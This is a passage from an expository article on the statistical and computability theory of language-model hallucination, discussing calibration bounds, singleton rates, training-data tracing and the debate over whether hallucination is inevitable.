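| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.23 |

The model in the last row is the one a user would want, but it has by far the highest loss. As with the election years in the news summaries, training moves the model towards the proportions in its data, even when the rarer version is the current one.

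The answer depends on how the system picks tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, it answers "Keller" every time, and the 30 correct pages have no visible effect. If it picks at random according to the probabilities, it answers "Keller" 70% of the time, and someone who asks three times has a 63% chance of getting both names (1 − 0.7³ − 0.3³). Either way, each answer is a plain statement with no hint that the sources disagree.

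Context can help a model choose between the versions. Suppose "2024" appears before the director's name on 20 of the recent pages and on 2 of the old ones, which mention a planned exhibition. After text containing "2024", the best estimate of the probability of "Okafor" is 20/22, or about 0.91. A model that otherwise gives the wrong answer may therefore give the right one when the question includes the year. Other clues, such as whether the text reads like a medical journal or an online forum, can help in the same way if the model has learned to use them.

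The 0.7 in this example measures how common a false statement is. A model's probabilities can match its training text perfectly and still be badly calibrated about the truth. The base models that Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated were presumably answering questions on which most of the training text is right.

### Copied and invented errors

A language model's false statements can be copied from its training text or invented, meaning that they did not appear there. "Vegetative electron microscopy" is almost certainly a copied error. Removing the pages that contain a false statement can prevent the model from copying it, but this method does not work for invented errors.

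If a training corpus is open, anyone can download it and search for the statement directly. Cheng and colleagues showed how to do this at scale when they searched close to 4 trillion tokens of training data for old Wikipedia articles. They built an index and retrieved the ten documents that shared the most distinctive words with each article. They then counted the single-character changes needed to turn each document into a version of the article, and accepted the document as a copy if the count was less than 20% of its length.

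Someone tracing a false claim to training text would search for its exact wording, then for paraphrases. They would read the pages found, because a page may contain "vegetative electron microscopy" only because it reports that the phrase is nonsense. They should also count the pages with the correct statement, since the balance of false and correct statements affects what the model learns.

A match between a model's error and a page of training text is most convincing as evidence of copying when the wording is strange. If a model gives the wrong year for an election, some page somewhere will contain the same wrong year by chance. Proving that a particular page caused the error would require retraining the model without that page, as Raunak and colleagues did with sentence pairs, and this is rarely affordable for a large model.

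Finding no match is weaker evidence, because the corpus may contain the claim in other words or another language. Some errors fall between the two categories. The poisoned medical models produced harmful statements on topics that the false articles did not target, so a search for those statements might find nothing even though false text caused them.

Outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial models. Snoswell and colleagues point out that OpenAI and many other developers don't give precise details of their training data, so the researchers had to infer the source of "vegetative electron microscopy" by comparing models. For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can establish whether GPT-5 copied "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" or made it up.

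### What cleaning the data could remove

Common Crawl leaves most of the cleaning to the developers who use its data. Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* explains that Common Crawl deliberately does little curation so that researchers can use the data for many purposes. Developers can delete an error with a keyword filter only after someone has noticed it, and Snoswell and colleagues note that a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete articles like theirs, which explain the mistake.

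Restricting the data to trusted sources would remove many errors that nobody has identified. Alber and colleagues sorted the parts of The Pile by how easily a stranger could add misinformation, and classed the open web as vulnerable and collections of medical papers as stable. They also classed old books as stable because nobody can now tamper with them, but acknowledged that the books may contain outdated medicine. Errors can also come from scientific journals, as "vegetative electron microscopy" did.

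Outdated text is easier to reduce than conflicts between sources. Better removal of near-duplicates would help, and so would deliberately repeating the current version, which appears to have aligned Pythia with the Wikipedia of March 2020. To resolve a conflict, someone has to decide which version is right, and for many questions no one has settled that.

Alber and colleagues tried checking the output instead. Their program extracts medical claims from a model's text and compares them with a database of about 416,000 known relationships between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, but nearly one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. This kind of check can catch a false claim whatever its origin, whereas cleaning the training data can prevent only errors copied from that data. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can invent errors even when its training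 text contains none.

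## An unlisted birthday and the statistics of rare facts

Six months before the PGGB test, the same team asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of team member Adam Tauman Kalai. They told the model to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01", all of which are wrong. According to OpenAI's preprint on the work, his birthday is in autumn.

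A model that had copied one false date from its training text, as GPT-3 copied "vegetative electron microscopy", would probably have given that date every time. Three different dates look more like guesses. Kalai and colleagues trace such guesses to the goal of pretraining in their proof.

### Why the loss favours a guess

Pretraining minimises the average loss, which amounts to choosing the parameters that make the training text as probable as possible. This is a form of maximum-likelihood estimation. Suppose the training text contains the words "Mia Holdner's birthday is", the name has not appeared earlier in training, and nothing in the text so far gives a clue to the date. A date almost certainly comes next. The table compares three predictions, assuming all 365 dates are equally likely.

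| Prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every date | 5.90 |
| 90% for one date, the rest spread over the other 364 | 8.18 |
| 99% for "I don't know", the rest spread over all 365 dates | 10.51 |

Spreading the probability evenly gives the lowest loss. Moving it to "I don't know" gives the highest of the three, because the writer knew Holdner's birthday and stated it, just as the journalists knew the election year in the news summaries. When the trained model later completes such a sentence, it picks one of the dates and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

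Adding abstentions to the training text has a limited effect. If half of the sentences about unfamiliar people ended in "I don't know", the best prediction would give that reply a probability of one half and divide the rest among the possible dates. The model would then abstain as often as the writers did. But the writers abstained when they didn't know a date, which has little to do with whether the date is missing from the model's training text.

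A language model can easily avoid such errors by always writing "I don't know" or by reciting training documents at random, but it would then predict new text very poorly. A model that matched the true distribution of text perfectly would also avoid them, but it would need an impractical amount of training data. The proof therefore has to show that a model which predicts well after training on a limited amount of text must sometimes write falsehoods.

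### Writing valid text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the apparently easier task of judging whether a finished text is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid. Their argument is a reduction, a proof that one problem is at least as hard as another. Any language model can be used as a classifier for Is-It-Valid, so if the classifier must make mistakes, the model must make them too.

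Let X be the set of all plausible texts, which the proof takes to be finite. Every text in X is either valid or an error. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them. The training text comes from a probability distribution p that gives errors no probability at all. The trained model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

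err = p̂(E)

The test for the classifier is a 50/50 mixture. Half of the examples come from p, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked from E with equal probability. The model labels a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, and labels it an error otherwise. This threshold is the probability that each error would have if a model wrote nothing but errors, chosen at random. The share of the mixture that gets the wrong label is err_iiv. Theorem 1 then holds for every model:

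err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. If T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then

δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

In words, δ is the difference between how often the model writes texts from T and how often such texts occur in real writing.

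In an invented example, a world contains 1,000 people and one fact about each, a birthday, and real text mentions every birthday equally often. Each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors, and the threshold is 1/364,000. Two models have learned the same 800 birthdays. The first guesses the remaining 200, and the second never mentions those people.

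| | Model that guesses | Model that only repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each learned birthday | 1/1,000 | 1/800 |
| Probability of each date for the other 200 people | 1/365,000 | 0 |
| err_iiv | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| δ | 0 | 0.20 |
| Lower bound on err from Theorem 1 | 0.197 | Below 0 |
| Actual err | 0.199 | 0 |

When used as classifiers, both models wrongly reject the 200 birthdays they have not learned. For the model that guesses, the theorem's bound is within a fraction of a percentage point of the real error rate. The other model never hallucinates, which the theorem permits because that model's δ is large. Its δ is large because it writes only about the 800 familiar people, while 80% of real text is about them.

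The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the misclassified texts are errors to which the model assigns too much probability. Each one adds more than 1/|E| to the model's error rate, err, but only 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, so they contribute at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, the mislabeled texts are valid ones that the model gives too little probability. If B is the set of all texts below the threshold, real text falls in B with probability p(B), which is twice what these mistakes add to err_iiv. The model's output falls in B with the same probability, to within δ. Valid texts in B make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, because there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output in B must be errors, and adding these to the errors above the threshold gives the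 theorem.

The theorem covers any method that fits a probability distribution to text, whether or not it uses a Transformer or writes one token at a time. OpenAI's preprint stresses that the result doesn't depend on writing token by token, because people often blame hallucination on a model starting a sentence it cannot truthfully finish. That may well happen too.

### Why training should make δ small

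The theorem has force only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that minimising the loss makes it so. Suppose someone multiplies the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescales all the probabilities so that they again add up to 1. The average loss on real text changes by

−p(T) log s + log(1 + (s − 1) p̂(T))

At s = 1, before any rescaling, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), which has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s in one direction lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues expect training to find easy improvements of this kind. The argument requires a model flexible enough to approximate the rescaling, which seems a safe assumption with billions of parameters.

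A small δ is also a weak requirement. A model that gives every text in X the same probability has a δ of zero, even though it has learned nothing. δ measures calibration at a single threshold, whereas the usual measures average over many.

There is some direct evidence for calibration. Plots from 2023, reprinted in OpenAI's preprint, show that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but the version after reinforcement learning was not. Nakkiran and colleagues later found the same contrast for short open answers. But these studies measured calibration on answers to test questions, whereas δ concerns all the plausible texts a model might write.

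The slope argument also applies to the loss on fresh text from p, which can differ from the loss on the training examples. If the training text in the table above covers only the 800 familiar people, the model that only repeats has a loss of 6.68 on that text, and the model that guesses has a loss of 6.91. A model that trains for too long on a small corpus could therefore move towards repetition, and its δ would grow. Developers normally try to prevent this, because such a model predicts new text badly.

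### Facts that appear once

Theorem 1 gives a number only once err_iiv is known. For birthdays, err_iiv depends on how often a new question is about a person whose birthday was missing from the training text. Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the probability that the next observation will be something new. Alan Turing estimated it as the share of observations so far that have occurred exactly once, a method I. J. Good published in 1953.

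Suppose a reader notes ten mentions of birthdays in newspapers. Four are of Einstein's, three are of Marie Curie's, and the other three are of people mentioned only once. Those three out of ten give an estimated chance of roughly 30% that the next mention will be of someone new. We can see why by setting aside each mention in turn and checking whether the other nine include the same person. They don't in exactly three cases, the people mentioned once. Ten mentions are too few for a reliable estimate, but the error shrinks as the number of mentions grows.

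Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate, sr, in the same way, as the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the total number of training examples. In the newspaper example, three of the five people are singletons, but the singleton rate is 30% because famous people account for most of the mentions.

The theorem on singletons concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern can predict. Each question c has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possible answers and independently of the answers to all other questions. The training text sometimes gives the correct answer and sometimes abstains, and both count as valid. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c. With a probability of at least 99%, every training method produces a model for which

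err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The numerator, 2, is the number of valid responses (the correct date and "I don't know"). The third term allows for bad luck in the training sample and shrinks as N grows.

The central step of the proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, treats the answers to questions missing from the data as if they were drawn at random after training ended. The analysis can do this because training gives no information about those answers. The classifier's labels are already fixed by then, so the classifier is wrong half the time on average on the part of the 50/50 mixture that concerns missing questions. Twice err_iiv is therefore about equal to the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

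Take a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates, 100 million training examples about birthdays and a δ of zero. The second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. The bound is

err ≥ 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − 0 ≈ 0.18

so the model gives a wrong date in at least 18% of its responses.

Kalai and colleagues also prove that the bound is close to the best possible, by describing a calibrated model that does hardly any worse. It memorises every answer in its training data. For any other question it abstains as often as real text would, and otherwise picks an answer at random. With a probability of at least 99%, its error rate is no more than

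sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

where max|E_c| is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. The table gives both limits for a singleton rate of 20%.

| Training examples about birthdays | Every calibrated model errs at least | The memorising model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | No limit (the formula is negative) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
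| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The memorising model could avoid all errors by giving up calibration. It treats questions it has seen differently from questions it has not, so it could easily abstain on all the unfamiliar ones. But it would then abstain more often than people do in the training text. This would raise its δ to about 0.20, and the theorem would no longer imply that it must make errors.

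### The earlier theorem

The link between singletons and hallucination comes from Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. Their theorem has no prompts and no abstentions. A model simply writes documents, each of which contains at most one fact, and the question is how many of those facts are false. For n training documents, and with a probability of at least 99%,

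hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

This version assumes that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true, and that the model has no information about which of them are more common. Kalai and Vempala also give a weaker version that allows some variation. Their measure of miscalibration is stricter than δ, because it compares the model with real text at many levels of probability.

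"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" uses as its main example a sentence about someone who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody could infer such a detail from other text, and far more false statements of this kind are possible than true ones. If half of such statements appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model that writes about people's lunches will invent about half of what it writes.

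The earlier theorem is of little use for birthdays. Each person has one true date and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which is more than the singleton rate of 0.20 it is subtracted from. The later theorem reduces this term to 2/364. It also allows abstentions. The earlier theorem did not, which left it open to the objection that models hallucinate only because nobody taught them to say "I don't know".

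Even a corpus as large as the web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala argue that in many kinds of data, a steady share of items appears exactly once however large the sample grows, because new rare items keep arriving. Minutes of public meetings, for example, are full of details that nobody repeats. Developers also delete duplicates, which may leave some repeated facts appearing only once.

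### Films, biographies and deliberate repetition

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) used controlled training runs to test how closely trained models follow the theorem about idealised facts. They first used films from the database IMDb, each written as a list of actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. By varying how often each film recurred in the training data, they could set the singleton rate anywhere between about 0% and 100%.

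They trained bigram models, which predict each item on the list from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 examples and then generated 10,000 lists. A list counted as a hallucination if it matched no real film, for example because it paired *Dune: Part Two* with the wrong director.

The hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50% as the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%. The theorem predicts the direction of this change. The slope of one half doesn't contradict the theorem, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose with the singleton rate. But Miao and Kearns used the inequality as a guide and did not check it term by term. They report that the exact relationship varied with the type of model and the data.

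Part of the slope may have another explanation. In a training set of fixed size, more repetition means fewer different films, so a bigram model has less material to splice together. Repeating the test with the number of different films held constant would help separate the two effects.

The second experiment held the singleton rate fixed and changed calibration instead. Miao and Kearns counted 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, one extra time each, which made the model overconfident about those films. Miscalibration rose, and in some cases the hallucination rate fell by half. When they counted every example an extra time, the proportions returned to what they had been and the benefit disappeared. This is fairly good evidence for the trade-off in the theorem, since counting 6% of the examples an extra time barely changes the singleton rate.

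They then fine-tuned four small Transformers on 10,000 invented biographies with details such as birth dates, home towns and employers. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut hallucination by about 40% in one model, T5-Small, at a singleton rate of 27.65%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while the accuracy of a model trained without the repetition kept improving slowly.

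This last result is harder to interpret. If the copies count as training examples, they lower the singleton rate from 27.65% to about 18% while the repetition lasts, so the fall in hallucination might come from fewer singletons as easily as from worse calibration. In the two GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. GPT-2 is closer in design to current language models than T5 is, so the method that worked on T5-Small may not work on them.

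Kalai and colleagues write that this study "largely corroborates" their theorem. It is not a fully independent check, because its acknowledgments include Kalai and Vempala for discussions, and the initials and institutions of its two listed reviewers match theirs. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) goes further and treats the theorem as a way to estimate hallucination rates from simple counts of the training data, if the model is well calibrated. That condition matters because, in the bigram models, the singleton rate alone would have overstated hallucination by a factor of about two.

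### Statements outside the training data

Bad calibration lets some models avoid hallucinating, such as the one that only repeats 800 birthdays, but most badly calibrated models would still hallucinate. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use the framework of the 2024 theorem to attribute unavoidable hallucination to a model's innovation rate, the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data.

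One direction is obvious. If the training data is all true, every false statement is a new one, so a model that never writes anything new never hallucinates. For the other direction, let K be the largest number of facts that the world can contain, and let U be the set of statements missing from the training data. Das and Srivastava prove that a model with any innovation at all also hallucinates, with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. They also bound the rate. For any ε between K/|U| and 1, with a probability of at least 1 − ε,

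hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(ε|U|))

If there are 1,000 missing statements for every fact, then with 95% confidence at least 98% of the model's new statements are false. The formula does not include calibration, so poor calibration does not help a model unless it also stops making new statements.

The result also revises what the 2024 paper implied about larger corpora. Without the assumption that the missing statements are equally common on average, the error term in the earlier bound grows with the number of training documents. The bound eventually becomes empty, which left open the possibility that enough training text would remove the need to hallucinate. Das and Srivastava drop that assumption and obtain a bound that doesn't depend on the size of the corpus:

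hallucination rate ≥ missing mass/(K + 1) − 1/(ε|U|) − miscalibration

Dividing by K + 1 weakens this bound considerably. In a world with a million facts, a missing mass of 20% guarantees a hallucination rate of only about 0.00002%, before the other terms reduce it further. The bound closes a loophole in principle, but it is far too weak to predict how often a model errs. The bound based on the innovation rate is much tighter, and a developer with access to the training data can estimate that rate.

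In their own small test, they used 2,350 customer reviews to train models that predict each word from the one to six words before it, then asked a person and four language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of texts judged implausible closely tracked the share that was new. The test measures whether a text is plausible as a review, not whether a factual claim is true.

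The framework also treats all new statements as equally doubtful. A model that has learned arithmetic can write a correct sum that appears nowhere in its training data, and a model that has learned some geography can correctly infer that a person born in Lyon was born in France. Much of a language model's value comes from producing new, correct statements like these.

### What the theorems leave out

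Real facts are less arbitrary than the theorems assume. Kalai and Vempala point out that facts overlap, since a person who ate at a restaurant last Tuesday has also eaten there at some time. Habits make some facts predictable, such as what someone had for lunch if they eat the same thing every day. Kalai and Vempala also accept that features of real text, such as documents containing several facts, might lower the minimum rate of hallucination.

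The theorem with prompts also assumes that users' questions cover the same things, in the same proportions, as the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it doesn't hold. More errors are likely if users ask about obscure people, but users who ask mainly about famous people would see fewer. The accuracy of full-sized models on rare facts has to be measured.

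The theorems' most important limit is that they explain errors only in base models, the only models for which OpenAI's preprint says hallucination is inevitable. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could reply to "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", say "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated as a model of human text, but this wouldn't harm its users. Some computer scientists claim to have proved that every model must hallucinate, but their argument is based on the theory of computation, not on rare facts.

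When DeepSeek-V3 gave the three dates, its developers had already turned it from a base model into an assistant, and the prompt invited it to abstain. The theorems explain why pretraining would leave it with many plausible dates and no tendency to abstain, but not why post-training failed to correct this. Kalai and colleagues blame that failure on tests that reward guessing.

### References and models that fit poorly

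References are the hardest case for an explanation based on singletons. The same team asked three assistants for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong answers, according to OpenAI's preprint. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave another from MIT in 2007. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon University in 2001.

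A dissertation title is unlikely to be a singleton. Authors and universities want people to find their work, so publications tend to appear on personal pages, in CVs, in several indexes and in other papers' reference lists. The minimum error rate given by the singleton theorem is therefore small or zero, yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting research with invented court cases.

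This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a minimum and allows for other causes, but it means that singletons cannot be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues attribute invented references to a poor model, one that fits the facts badly even though the data contains them. Either no setting of the model's parameters can represent the facts, or training has failed to find a good setting.

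Their clearest example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two before it. Give it two openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The only valid endings are "her mind" for the first and "his mind" for the second. A trigram model sees only "out of" in both cases, so it must give "her" the same probability, say q, after each. If these are the only two endings and both openings are equally common, its error rate is

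½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

whatever q is. More training text would not help, because the word that settles the matter lies outside the model's view.

Theorem 1 covers this case too. Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any model of a given type can reach on Is-It-Valid. When each question has exactly one valid answer and at least C choices, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

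with no calibration term at all. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is ½, so the error rate is at least ½, which matches the direct calculation.

Counting letters is a more recent example. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" across ten trials, although there is only one. The model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", so it has no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. OpenAI's preprint assumes that the two models had similar training data and concludes that R1 is a better model for this task.

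The case is weaker for references. Nobody in this line of work has shown what prevents a large model from storing a title that its training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity, since even a very large model must fit an enormous number of facts of all kinds into its parameters. They note that a database built from the same training text could supply the correct titles, and they recommend consulting one during generation. Such a database could not supply a birthday that the training text never mentions.

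## The proof that every model must hallucinate, and its critics

The theorems about singletons apply only to calibrated models. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue that every language model, calibrated or not, must hallucinate, whatever its design, training data or prompts. Both journalists and researchers have repeated this claim. The paper's theorems are correct, but "hallucinate" has an unusual meaning in them.

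### The definition and the theorems

Xu and colleagues set aside what sentences mean and work with functions. The ground truth, f, assigns exactly one correct output to every possible prompt. A language model, h, also assigns an output to every prompt, and it is computable, which means that a program can work out the output in a finite number of steps. Training supplies prompts with their correct outputs, and h⁽ⁱ⁾ is the model after i of these examples. The model hallucinates with respect to f if

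for every i, there is a prompt s such that h⁽ⁱ⁾(s) ≠ f(s)

To avoid hallucinating, a model must at some stage of training match f on every possible prompt. One wrong output is enough to fail, and so is a true answer worded differently from f's.

By Theorem 1, for any set of models that a program can list one after another, there is a computable truth function on which all the models hallucinate at every stage of training. Xu and colleagues say the theorem covers all existing models, because the running time of these models grows no faster than a fixed power of the prompt's length, and a program can list all models of that kind. Theorem 2 extends the result to a truth function on which each model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

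No program can list every computable model, so Theorem 3 treats each model separately. For each one, there is a computable truth function on which it hallucinates, again on infinitely many prompts. This function may differ from model to model.

### The diagonal argument

The proof uses a method Georg Cantor invented in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Suppose there are only three models and three yes/no prompts.

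| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Truth function | no | no | yes |

The truth function reverses the bold answers on the diagonal. Model A is therefore wrong on prompt 1, model B on prompt 2 and model C on prompt 3. Retraining model A would not help, because the retrained version has its own row and its own prompt on which it is wrong.

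The full proof lists every training stage of every model as a row and every possible prompt as a column. It then defines a truth function whose correct output for prompt i is some text other than the one row i gives. A program can compute this function by finding row i, running that model on prompt i and writing something different. Every model, at every stage of training, therefore gives a wrong output for at least one prompt.

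For Theorem 2, the correct output for prompt i differs from the outputs of the models in the first i rows. Such an output always exists, because there are infinitely many possible texts. The model in row 5 is then wrong on prompt 5 and every later prompt.

### A truth function made to defeat the models

In this construction, the correct answer to "Is a shark a fish or a mammal?" is defined as something that a particular model does not say, regardless of the facts about sharks. Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hallucination is unavoidable in practice, because their formal world "is a part of the real world". This is the weakest step in the argument. The theorems establish that each model fails on some possible truth function, but not that the function describing birthdays, abbreviations or court cases is one on which it fails.

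Every truth function in their theorems is computable, so some program gets all of its outputs right and is a model that does not hallucinate on that function. The function was built so that every model on a particular list gets some outputs wrong, and this program is not on that list. A lookup table could store the meaning of PGGB in one line, so the theorems can't explain why three assistants got it wrong.

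Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover errors on problems the model can compute. They also prove that if a program can list a set of possible truth functions, some model can learn any function in the set from a finite number of examples and then make no errors. The model can do this by going through the list and using the first function that fits every example so far.

Their argument is stronger for specific problems that take too long to compute. For example, a list of all strings of n letters using only "a" and "b" has 2ⁿ entries, so for large enough n no existing model has time to write it. They gave this task to five models from 2023 and 2024 and told them not to answer with a script. Llama 2 succeeded for strings of up to two letters and the two versions of GPT-4 for up to six, but all five models failed at seven. The correct answer for seven letters has only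 128 strings, or 896 letters, which is well within what the models could write, so a shortage of computing time probably doesn't explain these failures.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suppose users send prompt 1 half of the time, prompt 2 a quarter of the time, prompt 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 prompts and wrong on all the rest is wrong on infinitely many, but users see an error only about once in a million prompts (1/2²⁰). Real models also have a maximum prompt length, so the number of prompts they can receive is finite.

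Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, overlook this difference. They restate Theorem 2 and conclude from it that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which doesn't follow. Their proof also contains a slip. It should return to each model infinitely often, but it picks the model for prompt k with the formula k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so each model comes up only once.

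Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, measure how likely errors are instead of counting them. Each prompt has a set of acceptable outputs, and the hallucination probability is the chance that a model's output for a random prompt is outside that set. They prove that, with enough data, one training method can bring this probability below any target with any desired level of confidence.

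The theorem's two main assumptions are that the training prompts are drawn independently from the same distribution as users' prompts, and that every training answer is acceptable. To know in advance how much data is enough, a developer also needs a limit on how common long prompts are. The theorem assumes nothing about grammar or meaning, and the truth function does not have to be computable.

The proof uses rote memorisation. The program stores every training prompt with its answer, repeats the answer if the prompt recurs, and returns an empty text for any other prompt. The proof fixes a length n that prompts rarely exceed. There are only finitely many prompts up to that length, so with enough data the program stores all of them except some very rare ones. The long prompts and the rare short ones together have a small probability.

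If prompts use A different characters and at most a share r of them are longer than n characters, a sufficient number of training examples is

m = (A^(n+1) / r) × ln(A^(n+1) / 2r)

where r must be less than half the target error rate and less than half the accepted risk of missing the target. Take 27 characters (the alphabet and a space), and suppose that 0.4% of prompts are longer than 20 characters. To get the hallucination probability below 1% with 99% confidence, the formula asks for about 2 × 10³⁴ examples. Llama 3.1 405B trained on about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens.

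Suzuki and colleagues admit that the data needed "can be huge". They also prove that in the worst case it grows exponentially with prompt length for any method, because without assumptions about language, one prompt gives no information about another. Real language is highly structured, so they expect practical models to need far less data, but they don't estimate how much. They conclude that if hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. This is logically correct, but it is of little help to a developer who can't collect 10³⁴ examples.

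The two theorems can hold for the same model and the same truth function. Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the diagonal argument to produce a single truth function that makes every computable model wrong on infinitely many prompts. No program can compute this function, since it differs from every program's output, but the memorising program can still train on examples from it. However many examples it stores, it remains wrong on infinitely many prompts, though the chance of being given one of them keeps falling as the training data grows.

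Which result matters more depends on how the model is used. Suzuki and colleagues point out that the theory of data compression treats failures as negligible if their probability can be made as small as desired. That standard is reasonable for ordinary users, but less so if an attacker is searching for prompts that make the model fail.

### Abstention and coverage

The memorising program never states anything false, because all its answers come from correct training data. Its only "hallucinations" are empty replies. The definition used by Xu and colleagues similarly counts "I don't know" as an error unless it is the exact output of f.

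Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may refuse any number of questions. But once it answers a question from outside its training data, the diagonal argument can produce a truth function that makes the answer wrong. OpenAI calls the claim that hallucinations are inevitable a common misconception, because models can abstain when uncertain.

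A model that always abstains is useless, so Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, asks how many questions a system can answer if it must never give a wrong answer. For some sets of questions, no program can answer every one correctly, even if it is free to abstain on all questions outside the set.

In a standard example, an assistant receives the text of a program and is asked whether the program prints "no" when it runs on its own text. The assistant must answer correctly if the program prints "yes" or "no", but may abstain if it does anything else, such as running forever. We can then write a program D that passes any text it receives to the assistant, then prints "yes" if the assistant answers "yes" and "no" otherwise.

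When D runs on its own text, it prints "yes" if the assistant answers "yes", so that answer is wrong. If the assistant answers "no" or abstains, D prints "no", so the correct answer was "yes". In either case, the assistant has answered wrongly or abstained on a question it was supposed to answer.

Imamura gives a similar example from mathematics. In any consistent formal theory with enough arithmetic, no program can answer "yes" to every statement that the theory proves and "no" to every statement that it disproves. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, or to a program that looks up birthdays in a database and abstains when a name is missing. Imamura says that the theorem does not estimate how often real models hallucinate.

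Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "inevitable". Xu and colleagues show that no model can give the correct output for every prompt under every possible truth function. OpenAI argues that a model never has to state a falsehood. Both claims are true, but we can't infer from either how often a model must be wrong if it answers a useful share of ordinary questions.

### Writing only valid text, or all of it

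A separate line of theory considers a program that can choose what to write. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe this as a game. An adversary secretly picks a language, meaning any infinite set of strings, from a known list of candidates, then reveals its strings one at a time. After each one, the program must write an unseen string from that language. It gets no feedback and sees no examples of invalid strings. The program succeeds if, after some finite number of steps, everything it writes is valid.

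Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm succeeds for every list of languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that for many such lists, no algorithm can work out which language the adversary picked. The generator can eventually stop making errors, though it can't tell when it has reached that point.

An example with whole numbers shows how this works. The candidates are:

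1. all whole numbers, positive and negative
2. 0 and above
3. −1 and above
4. −2 and above, and so on

Suppose the generator has seen 3, −1 and 8. The −1 rules out language 2, but all the others still fit. A simple strategy is to write from the first language on the list that fits, which here is the language of all whole numbers. If the true language is "−1 and above", the generator may write −40, which is invalid. No later example will rule out its choice, so it may keep making such errors forever. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) describes this as the basic flaw in the strategy.

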